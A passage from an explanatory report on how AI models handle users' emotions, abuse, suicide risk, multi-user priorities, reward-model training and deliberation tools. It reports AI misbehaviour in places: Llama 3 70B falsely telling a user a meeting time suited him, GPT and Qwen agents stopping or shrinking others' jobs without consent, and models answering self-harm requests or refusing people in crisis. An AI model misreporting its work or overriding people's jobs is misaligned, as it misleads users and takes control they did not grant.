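A considerate friend might also hold back criticism from someone who is very upset and raise it the next day. Li and colleagues looked at single replies, so they could not tell whether a model would return to the criticism later. An assistant could ask whether the user wants an opinion now or just wants to talk. Without a step like this, a user who is sad every day might never hear the criticism.

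### From annoyed to infuriated

Li and colleagues told the models which emotion a user felt but did not vary how strong it was. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (April 2026), Patel, Liang and colleagues tested joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity at intensities from 1 to 10. Mild anger was expressed as "that's a bit annoying", and extreme anger as "THIS IS INFURIATING!!!" They added these messages to factual questions, to requests for feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems, and to text likely to provoke offensive replies.

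Emotion changed accuracy on the factual questions by at most about 2 per cent, and toxicity scores fell by less than 2 per cent for every emotion. Feedback changed more. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had a model choose the more positive of two pieces of feedback, one written with the emotional message and one without it. If emotion made no difference, each would be chosen half the time. The feedback written with the emotional message was chosen 61 to 73 per cent of the time when the message was model-written and encouraging, but only 22 to 27 per cent of the time when it was model-written and insecure.

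Insecure users seem to have received less praise, which is surprising if models protect vulnerable people from criticism. But a reply's positivity reflects both its tone and its judgment of the work. A sympathetic reply to an anxious poet may sound less positive than a cheerful one without being any more critical of the poem. The experiment also relied on one model, GPT-4o mini, to write most of the messages, answer them and judge the answers, and the researchers did no significance tests. Their main results combine all intensities of each emotion, so they do not show whether an infuriated user was treated differently from an annoyed one.

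Expressing an emotion more strongly hardly changes how accurately AI models answer, at least on medical exam questions. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) began each question with a statement such as "I am angry", "I am very angry" or "I am extremely angry". The accuracy of three models stayed close to its usual level at every intensity. In a wider set of tests, emotion had the largest effect on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

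Patel and colleagues cite earlier studies, from 2023 and 2024, which reported that adding emotional phrases to a request ("emotional prompting") improved the answers. Results for politeness have been inconsistent. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that rude prompts produced more correct answers to multiple-choice questions, while *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that the best tone depended on the model. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 88.6 per cent of 570 questions correctly when the prompt was flattering, 88.5 per cent when it was very polite and 89.0 per cent when it was rude. Users asking factual questions therefore have little to gain from pleading or swearing.

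### Why feedback is different

Yang and colleagues also found that expressing emotion had no additional effect when users repeatedly insisted on a wrong fact. Emotion could still have a large effect on feedback. The model may know the answer to an exam question, and the format requires it to choose one. When a user describes a quarrel, the model can reply fluently without saying who was right.

The two studies also counted different things. Yang and colleagues recorded a concession only when a model endorsed what the user was pushing. They would not have counted a model that switched to saying "it's a complex issue" as conceding, but Li and colleagues would have counted it as no longer disagreeing. A sad user could therefore get both less agreement and less criticism.

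The users in the test by Yang and colleagues were also already pressing for a particular answer, so emotion had less to add. Li and colleagues compared emotional users with users who applied no pressure. Their study also used somewhat older models, so the effect on feedback may be smaller now. Emotion can also affect factual accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to sound warm made more factual errors when users were sad.

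### When the user is abusive

Some users express strong feelings by insulting the assistant. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless tasks, such as fixing code or planning something, in English and Chinese. Over five messages, the user went from a neutral request through frustration and insults to sustained abuse. Each model had 48 of these conversations.

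Half the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the conversation over by the fifth message, without offering to resume it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 31 per cent of the time, Qwen3 Max 27 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 21 per cent. The other four models never did, but some gave more help than others.

| Model | Ended the conversation for good | Still did some work on a task in the last reply |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
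| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 48 | 7 of 48 |

Fable 5 nearly always objected to the user's tone, and both Claude models always said they were still available, so the user could return to the task. But someone swearing at an assistant because their code is due in an hour would get more immediate help from Grok. Guey and colleagues did not check the quality of the work.

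On the same two sets of tasks, frustration without personal insults ended 1 of 64 conversations, compared with 11 of 96 for escalating abuse. The conversations differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that users can say they are angry about a problem without losing the assistant's help.

Rost, Figlia and Wallraff (2025), in *Stated Preference for Interaction and Continued Engagement (SPICE)*, asked four small models whether they would like to interact again with a user who had behaved in a given way. The models answered yes for 97.5 per cent of friendly exchanges and 17.9 per cent of abusive ones. These answers do not show how much help an abusive user would get. Rost and colleagues also mention that Anthropic lets some Claude models end conversations in rare cases of persistent abuse.

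### When distress means danger

The best reason for an assistant to respond to distress is that the user may be in danger. According to OpenAI figures cited in *Beyond the Flag* (2026), more than 1.2 million people a week have ChatGPT conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of these people tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died.

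When a user's distress is evidence that a life may be at stake, it changes what the assistant should do next. The assistant can respond to that distress without agreeing with the user or treating their opinions as more likely to be right.

Most distressed people are not in immediate danger, so false alarms are inevitable. If 100 of 100,000 conversations involved a crisis, a detector that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would raise 999 false alarms. Only about one flagged user in twelve would be in crisis. Sending every flagged user to emergency services would overwhelm the services and frighten many users. Asking each flagged user directly whether they are safe would burden them very little. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) cites evidence that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not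 cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure such thoughts.

### Quiet crises

In August 2026, Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded far better than older ones to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled when suicide came up in less clear-cut ways, such as in creative writing or role-play.

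Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, found a similar weakness when they gave five models about 2,000 messages from mental health datasets. The models generally responded well to people who said plainly that they were in crisis, but did worse with people who asked for dangerous information without mentioning how they felt, and sometimes simply answered the question. The share of replies that a judge model rated harmful ranged from 0.26 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 2.79 per cent for Grok 4 Fast, whose share was 17.5 per cent for messages about self-harm.

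People may also hint at suicide in culturally specific ways. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites simulations in which GPT-4o mini acknowledged such hints in 5.6 per cent of replies, GPT-4o in 8.3 per cent and GPT-5 in 41.7 per cent. The paper also warns that a model may respond well to distress in a single message but miss it when it emerges over a conversation. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) found that models were poor at recognizing the most dangerous cases in Chinese group chats until they had seen most of the conversation.

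Irrelevant details can affect whether an AI system detects suicide risk. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) included a patient with suicidal thoughts in its test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. A banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 versions that gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 that added normal test results. The study used 14 descriptions of suicidal patients in all, and the banner appeared for only four. It was also less reliable for patients who had thought of a specific method than for one who had not, although having a method in mind is usually more worrying.

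Other people can also make a crisis look less serious. In borderline medical cases, adding that friends or family had played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent. Slightly more than half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

Some people deny suicidal thoughts even when asked directly. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) cites a clinical study in which 78 per cent of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. A system that waits for users to show strong distress will therefore miss people who hide some or all of it. The system also needs to consider what users ask for and what has happened to them.

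### From noticing to helping

In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to direct users to help.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested these two steps separately. They gave eight models social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Sometimes they also told the model what the post contained, and sometimes they gave it a protocol written with clinicians. The protocol explained how to acknowledge the person's distress, check whether they were safe and connect them with support, with different instructions for each of three levels of concern.

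Telling models about the danger made them more likely to engage with the person, but did not reliably make their replies safer. The protocol consistently made replies safer and also reduced refusals. Refusing can be harmful because a person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may feel dismissed. Telling a model to take strong feelings more seriously may therefore achieve little without also telling it how to respond to them.

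Support can also depend on preparations the user made earlier. In 2026, OpenAI added a ChatGPT feature that lets users name a trusted person for the chatbot to contact if the user seems at risk of suicide. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting it up could be difficult for someone already in crisis. An assistant could suggest the feature while the user is well and better able to choose a contact.

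## How do assistants shared by many people set priorities?

An assistant that gives in to a pushy user in a private chat mainly lets that user down, but when several people share the assistant, giving in to one usually takes something from the others. This is most visible in group chats, homes and workplaces. It also happens in training, because all of a chatbot's users share a model that learned from the judgments of many people who disagreed.

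In *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) designed a household agent to handle conflicts such as one between a child who likes bright lights and a neurodivergent relative who needs dim ones. The agent tracks what each person needs and tries to mediate, and the household can limit how much it decides alone. For workplace assistants, researchers have mostly given priority to people with higher rank.

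### Weights that follow rank

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, by Yang and colleagues, uses a weighted sum whose weights come from outside the assistant. Some limits apply before the assistant calculates the sum. For example, it may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting one. If the chief executive wants to halt a project and ten engineers want to continue it, the project stops, however strongly the engineers feel.

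Yang and colleagues test whether models follow explicit rules like this one, and leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to later work. They do not recommend the hierarchy for real workplaces. They say authority should come from a policy people can inspect, such as one based on ownership or consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

In the study, 26 models did three kinds of task. In the first, they chose which of several people's instructions to follow and then carried them out. In the second, they guarded restricted information, and in the third, they arranged meetings. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the stronger models.

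| Model | Choosing whose instructions to follow | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets from unauthorized users | Serving authorized users | Arranging a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

These models could usually tell whose instructions took priority, but they followed those instructions less reliably when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 94.2 per cent when users agreed and 86.8 per cent when they did not. Job titles also affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models tested for this. It lost 6.7 points when the prompt gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, although the prompt said to ignore titles.

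Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. In one conversation, Rupert said he was free on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00. Llama 3 70B, an older model, set the meeting for 10:30 and told him it had found a time that worked for him as well. Part of the difficulty seems to be keeping track of separate people. When a single organizer answered from everybody's calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points, even though the constraints were the same.

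### Ranking people outside the model

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, also rank users by authority, but they use ordinary software around the model to enforce the ranking. A mediation layer calculates each person's weight:

weight = *φ*(own authority level) ÷ sum of *φ*(authority level) over all users

The function *φ* increases with a user's authority level and can be, for instance, the level itself or its square. Suppose a chief executive at level 10, a senior engineer at level 4 and an intern at level 1 share an assistant. If *φ* is the level itself, their weights are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. If *φ* is the level squared, the weights are 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01.

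Suppose the chief executive would gain 1 from a warmer office, the intern would lose 8, and the engineer doesn't care. With the first set of weights, the total is (10 × 1 − 1 × 8) ÷ 15, or about +0.13, so the assistant turns up the heating. If the levels are squared, the intern would have to lose more than 100 to prevent this. If the highest-ranking person calls something a core goal, the assistant must satisfy that goal before considering the weights.

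The system writes each person's reply in a separate thread that contains only that person's history, then checks the reply for leaks. Fan and colleagues tested it with four models on two of the tasks that Yang and colleagues devised. They report that it preserved privacy under every kind of attack in the tests and raised the score for serving authorized users by 28 to 39 points out of 100.

If an assistant weights users by rank, a junior employee can't outweigh a manager by writing more forcefully. But a junior employee who has more at stake than the manager still gets little weight, however they write.

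### Does the louder user win?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether an assistant favors the more forceful user in a shared conversation. Such a test would keep everyone's requests and rank the same and change only how strongly one person wrote. Yang and colleagues gave their simulated users temperaments such as "impatient", "aggressive" and "reserved", but did not compare how users with different temperaments fared.

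In the task about restricted information, unauthorized people sometimes claimed to be in a hurry or insisted on an answer. Scores were fairly similar with and without this pressure. Repeated requests were more of a problem for some models. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping secrets, for example, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. But these users were trying to get round an explicit rule, and a model might resist them better than it would resist a flatmate with a strong opinion about quiet hours.

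Where a person's instruction appears in a conversation may matter as much as their tone. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 openly available models pairs of conflicting instructions, one from a user and one from a saved note. When both were in the same message and a model followed one of them, it followed the first 72 to 95 per cent of the time. When they were in separate messages, this fell to 23 to 63 per cent, and most models favoured the later instruction.

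If the same is true of conflicts between people, pasting a whole group chat into one message would favour whoever spoke first, while sending the messages separately would often favour whoever spoke last. Someone who repeats a demand every hour is more likely to have sent the latest message, so insistence could work even if tone doesn't affect the model. The people whose requests were passed over might not notice, since at most 2.9 per cent of the replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged.

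Better evidence exists on how models respond to the reasons people give. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models assess 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. In one task, they divided $10,000 among several people. Models favoured people whose troubles had an outside cause, such as a layoff, over people who had quit a job or lost it through drinking. The stated cause mattered several times as much as the writer's apparent race or gender, and sometimes about ten times as much.

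This shows that models respond to what people say about their need, but whether someone is to blame for their situation is separate from how much they stand to lose. Someone who lost a job through drinking can face the same eviction as someone whose employer closed. Lukk did not vary how desperate people sounded. Anyone who tests this should probably disguise the comparison, because models overwhelmingly split the money equally when appeals differed only in the writer's name. The gap by race was about $36 when the comparison was obvious and $121 when other details of the appeals varied too.

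People who express strong feelings can also influence others in a chat before the assistant does anything. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025) discusses emotional contagion, in which one person's enthusiasm for a holiday destination leads others to rate it more highly, and suggests that language models could detect this by analysing sentiment in the group's messages. A system that simply added up everyone's enthusiasm would count some of the keenest person's enthusiasm more than once, because it also raised other people's ratings.

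An assistant could try to draw out quieter people instead, but its presence alone may not be enough. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three people exchanged about 15 messages in five minutes without an AI facilitator. Adding a facilitator increased the total, but the extra messages came from the AI.

### One assistant for everyone, or one each

Giving each person their own agent might seem fairer than having everyone share one, since each agent would represent one person's interests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements. In one test, researchers left computing jobs to run overnight on a budget too small for all of them, and conveyed how important their jobs were only through deadlines and consequences.

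In one scenario, four people wanted a total of 288 million tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process) from a budget of 100 million. Nadia needed 72 million to produce evidence for Monday's decision on a product launch. Viktor asked for priority for ten runs for a paper but admitted that the later ones would add less. Omar said his routine checks could be dropped, and Rosa said hers could wait until Friday. A sensible plan might run all of Nadia's jobs and about half of Viktor's.

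Across 22 scenarios of this kind, a single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they could not. In larger groups, many agents never did anything. Some GPT and Qwen agents intervened more, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per night. Nights with such takeovers usually produced more value overall, but the owners of those jobs might understandably object.

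Paliskara and colleagues also tried adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own. In one version, they told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value and not to give anyone more because they were responsive, cooperative or candid. With this instruction, the teams beat the single shared agent in groups of four and eight. The instruction combined several pieces of advice, so the result does not show how much ignoring people's manner helped.

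One weakness of relying on what people say about their deadlines is that Rosa gets less because she was honest. If this happened every week, she might start calling her work urgent.

In another test, groups shared a food order or a booking, and one person made a request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. With separate agents, the one that placed the order usually received the request but often went ahead before reading it. When the researchers reran failed orders and made agents read all their messages before checkout, Opus 5 honoured 73 per cent of the requests, compared with 46 per cent when they reran the orders without this requirement. A clear request with a good reason behind it can therefore fail because the agent acts before reading it.

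### What developers' rules say

Developers' published rules also deal with authority more than with strength of feeling. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets the company that deploys the model tell it how to prioritize different users. One user might have authority over a project's design and another over its resources, much as in a human organization.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, the developer who built the application or the user. In the October 2025 version, a later instruction can replace an earlier one at the same level. That makes sense when one person changes their mind, but if an application puts several people's messages into the single user role, the rule could favour whoever writes last.

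Neither rule gives a user extra weight for writing more forcefully. Both help most when somebody has already decided who is in charge, which is less likely among five flatmates than in a company.

### How a strong objection disappears in training

When nobody has set priorities, an assistant relies on what it learned in training. Developers commonly ask raters to choose the better of two answers, use those choices to build a reward model that scores answers, and then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores.

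Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, one with a joke. Eighty find the joke slightly funny and would gain 1 point each. The other 20 find it degrading and would lose 10 points each. The total is 80 − 200 = −120, so the answer with the joke does more harm than good.

The raters' choices show only that it won 80 to 20. The standard method, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the odds of choosing an answer depend on its lead in score:

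lead = ln(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39

If the 20 raters had lost 1,000 each, the lead would still be 1.39.

The next stage of training can make the imbalance worse. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and the developer pushes it only gently towards high scores, it might tell the joke 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the push is three times as strong, the odds become 4³ to 1, and it tells the joke 98 per cent of the time. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many developers also reduce the raters' choices to a majority vote before building the reward model. The 20 objections are then lost even earlier.

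Reducing people's judgments to a single winner can similarly hide answers that many people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), this step discarded four out of every five acceptances that one answer received, which made the answer look marginal.

### Why bland answers do well

When there are more than two possible answers, standard training favours those that few people dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this for chatbots by applying an older result about voting, which Halpern and colleagues explain. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the model's scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count, where an answer's score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

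Suppose a user wants a wedding speech and the candidates are a daring one (A), a pleasant one (B) and a dull one (C). Of 100 raters, 60 rank them A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Speech | Share of raters who prefer it to each alternative | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A, daring | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B, pleasant | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C, dull | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

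The pleasant speech wins, although most raters prefer the daring one. This protects the forty people who put the daring speech last, but the method doesn't measure how much they disliked it, so the result would be the same if they disliked it only slightly. The result also depends on including the dull speech, since without it the daring speech would win by 60 to 40. If the developer uses majority votes instead, the daring speech wins with or without the dull one, because it beats each of the others.

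### Keeping the strength of a preference

Developers have sometimes asked raters how much better the answer they preferred was, but made little use of this information. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who collected this information, used it to remove the weakest preferences, and treated the remaining comparisons as "binary and of equal weight".

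Meta went further with Llama 2 in 2023. Its raters used a scale that ran from barely better to significantly better, and a strong preference added a margin to the training formula:

loss = −ln *σ*(winner's score − loser's score − margin)

Here *σ* is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, so a larger margin makes the model's scores for the two answers differ more.

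A margin would help the 20 raters who hated the joke, but only a little. With a margin of 3 for the objectors and none for everyone else, the joke's lead falls from 1.39 to 1.12. When two answers are tied, a comparison with no margin pulls on the scores with a strength of 0.5, and no margin can raise this above 1, so a strong objection can count for at most twice as much as a mild preference. A margin could therefore reverse the result only if the objectors made up more than a third of the raters.

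*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares pairs of preferences to determine which is stronger. Its instructions for a language model acting as judge define a strong preference as one where the winning answer is clearly better. This definition measures the difference in quality between the answers, which may be small even when some people care a great deal about which one is chosen.

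Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay for the better answer and fit the reward model directly to those amounts. For the joke, the average would be (80 × 1 − 20 × 10) ÷ 100 = −1.2, so the answer without it would score higher. They argue that ordinary training already makes trade-offs without this information. In one standard training run, the model improved overall but got worse by its own measure on 27 per cent of the test prompts.

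One objection is that ordinary choices already contain information about how strong people's preferences are. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that people choose an answer more consistently when it is much better, so a reward model can learn the size of the difference from how often that answer wins. Whitfill and Slocum reply that raters usually compare a given pair only once, so there is no frequency to measure. A reward model can learn something from similar pairs, but it still can't distinguish between 100 people who all find a choice fairly close and two groups who disagree sharply, because both could produce a result of 80 to 20.

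Other researchers have worried that numerical ratings would be noisy, tiring and hard to compare between people. Whitfill and Slocum's raters took only about 6 to 10 per cent longer to give an amount than to choose an answer, though nobody actually had to pay the amount they gave.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest making raters comparable by dividing each person's amounts by how much those amounts usually vary. Like adjusting for each user's usual tone, this can hide a real difference in stakes. Suppose the 20 raters who hated the joke belong to a group that chatbots often insult, so their usual amounts are ten times as large as everyone else's. After the correction, each of their losses counts as 1. The average becomes (80 − 20) ÷ 100 = +0.6, which again favors the joke.

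## How do AI deliberation tools treat minorities that care strongly?

The 20 raters who hated the chatbot's joke were a minority, and each cared much more than the other 80 did. But people in a minority don't always care more. In an office of ten, the three people who want the window open may hardly care, while one of the seven who want it shut may care a lot because they have asthma.

A vote count reveals the three, but not the asthma. Online deliberation tools, which help groups discuss an issue and work towards a shared position, mostly rely on votes and rankings. Some do a lot to protect small groups, but they collect little information about which of those groups care most.

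### Inside the Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is one of the best-known AI mediators. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Groups usually had five members, and each question took about 15 minutes.

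1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election, in which everyone's vote has equal weight, and keeps the winner.
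5. The software repeats this to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's first statement.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The machine writes revised statements using the critiques, the original opinions and the first statement. Participants rank these too, then choose between the first statement and the best revision.

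The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs. A statement that would beat each of the others head to head wins. A further rule applies when there is no such statement.

Strong feeling can affect the result through what people write. If someone explains that they would lose their job under a policy, the first model may include that in a candidate statement. But the election uses only rankings. The researchers also asked participants to rate how important each question was, but the election ignores those ratings. The system can therefore detect that a group is a minority, but it can detect how strongly the group cares only from what its members write.

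### The minority's share of the statement

To find out whose views a group statement reflected, Tessler and colleagues used software to convert every opinion and statement into a list of numbers. They used these numbers to place each text on a line between a sentence supporting the proposal and a sentence opposing it, and then to estimate how far the minority's opinions had moved the statement towards the minority's side.

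Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Suppose the majority's opinions average +1 on the line and the minority's average −1. The first statement would be at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 and the revised one at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which is closer to the minority but still on the majority's side.

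The researchers defined the minority as the people on the less popular side of neutral, whether they held their view mildly or strongly. The extra weight may have gone mainly to people who cared strongly, but the averages would look the same if it had gone to people who wrote good critiques.

Although the statements moved towards the minority, people's own opinions more often moved towards the majority. Across three sets of groups, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved towards the majority. In a separate experiment, groups that only read one another's opinions did not become more united, so the effect of mediation probably didn't come only from people learning that they were outnumbered. The results don't show whether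 those who changed sides had cared much at the start.

### A second chance to object

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement tends to appeal to the majority, which prompts criticism from the minority that the revision then incorporates. To test whether the critiques mattered, they had the machine write some revisions without them. Participants ranked these below the revisions that used the critiques.

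This should help people with strong objections, who have the most reason to write a detailed critique. It may also help quiet people, since everyone answers the machine in private and nobody has to interrupt a meeting. But an early riser who dislikes arguments can still write "fine by me". The designers also acknowledge that the model's predictions of people's rankings might be wrong for those who struggle to express their views.

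The version they tested gives little advantage to persistence, because each person writes only one critique per question. A person could still use that critique to repeat their opinion, and it would be useful to test whether repetition changes the statement as much as a new reason does. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that the process could continue for more rounds. With ten rounds, people who had time to keep objecting would probably gain influence relative to those who had less time.

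Online discussions already have this problem. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that the design of most platforms favours "the loud, the persistent, and the provocative", and note that some platforms built for deliberation limit how often people can comment. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a limit that depends on how well a person's group is represented:

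challenges allowed per round = 3 + 2 × (1 − the group's share of representation)

Before rounding, the formula allows a member of a group with a 10 per cent share to challenge the AI's wording 4.8 times, compared with 3.4 times for a member of a group with an 80 per cent share. Small groups therefore get extra chances to object, whether or not they care more.

### Rankings, totals and vetoes

An earlier version of the Habermas Machine used strength of preference. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, its developers tried several ways of combining predicted scores, from adding up everyone's scores to considering only the least satisfied person. They prefer rankings because scores require the questionable assumption that one person's strength of preference can be compared directly with another's, and because scores may reward people who greatly exaggerate how much they like or dislike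 an option.

The example of the five flatmates shows what rankings lose and what they prevent. Suppose the three late risers and two early risers would honestly score three possible house rules from 0 to 10 as follows.

| Start of quiet hours | Each late riser | Each early riser | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight every night | 8 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| Midnight at weekends, 10 p.m. otherwise | 6 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
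| 10 p.m. every night | 3 | 9 | 27 | 3 |

The compromise has the highest total score and leaves the least satisfied person better off than any other rule would. But all three late risers rank midnight first, so midnight beats each of the other rules by 3 to 2 under the Schulze method. The result would be the same if the early risers gave midnight a 5.

Scores are easier to abuse than rankings, as the flatmates' race to exaggerate showed. If one late riser gives midnight a 10 and the compromise a 0, midnight's total rises to 28 and the compromise's falls to 24, so midnight wins. Judging each option only by its least satisfied person gives individuals even more power. An early riser who gives a 0 to everything except 10 p.m. can impose 10 p.m. on the whole flat. People can also rank options dishonestly, but the worst they can do to an option is put it last.

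The Habermas Machine wouldn't necessarily choose midnight. It writes its own options, and its developers trained it on statements that people had rated highly, so it might well find a compromise that the late risers also rank first. The minority depends heavily on the machine writing such a compromise, because the minority can't win the election if the majority prefers something else.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that the election could also use a different voting rule to deliberately amplify the minority's voice. This would amplify minorities that care only mildly as well as those that care strongly, unless the system had some other way to tell them apart.

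### Polis and the small group's veto

Polis, open-source software for consulting large numbers of people, instead has participants write short comments and vote on whether they agree with other people's. The software then places people with similar voting records near each other on a map and divides them into groups. Polis informed national policy on ride-sharing in Taiwan, according to *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026).

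Polis ranks comments by how well they do across all the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the organization behind Polis, explains how to work this out. For each group, the software calculates:

estimated agreement = (number who agree + 1) ÷ (number of votes + 2)

It then multiplies the results for all the groups together. Adding 1 and 2 makes the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted, and keeps a few early votes from making it extreme.

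Suppose a town consults 100 shoppers and 10 shopkeepers about cars on the high street, and the software puts the shopkeepers in their own group.

| Comment | Shoppers who agree | Shopkeepers who agree | Agreement overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cars every day | 98 of 100 | 1 of 10 | 90% | 0.97 × 0.17 = 0.16 |
| Ban cars on Saturdays | 75 of 100 | 7 of 10 | 75% | 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.50 |

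The daily ban is more popular, but the Saturday ban scores three times as high. The Computational Democracy Project designed the measure so that even one small group united against a comment can stop it from scoring well. In a transcript on SayIt, a speaker recalls the designer explaining that a group of five people would still appear on the map as a circle, next to the circle for a group of tens of thousands.

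The shopkeepers would have the same effect whether the ban merely annoyed them or put them out of business. Polis can let participants mark a comment as important, but the mark doesn't affect this score because the formula uses only vote counts.

The protection also depends on a minority voting as a distinct bloc on other issues, however much it has at stake on this one. Suppose 10 of the 100 shoppers are disabled and need a car to reach the shops, but vote like the other shoppers on everything else. The software would leave them in the shoppers' group. If they were the only shoppers to oppose the daily ban, the group's agreement would still be 91 ÷ 102, or 0.89. If they formed a separate group, its agreement would be 1 ÷ 12, or 0.08.

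Someone who cares about only one issue may not be placed in any group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* explains that people must usually cast at least seven votes before the software groups them. A resident who opens Polis to oppose the car ban, votes once and leaves is therefore left out of the groups, however much the ban matters to them.

Blair and colleagues object to using a single division into groups. They would instead divide people once for each comment, into those who agree with it and those who don't, then measure how well another comment does on both sides of each division and average the results. A comment about dropped kerbs might then separate the disabled shoppers from the rest, but with 100 comments, that division would make up only a hundredth of the average. In tests on real votes, their measures handled missing votes better than Polis's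 did. Missing votes are common because most people vote on only a few comments.

They also show that multiplying gives members of small groups more influence. Suppose one group has 70 people and another has 30, and two comments each have 60 supporters. The first comment is supported by 60 per cent of each group, so it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, leaving out the small adjustment for early votes. The second has 30 supporters in each group, which is 43 per cent of the larger group and all of the smaller one, so it scores 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a comment by its approval in the group that supports it least, so it would rank the first comment higher, by 0.6 to 0.43. Neither platform takes into account how strongly people agree.

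### A statement for every twenty people

A group that only needs to describe its members' opinions can use several statements. Generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write a short list of statements and entitles each sufficiently large subgroup to be represented on it.

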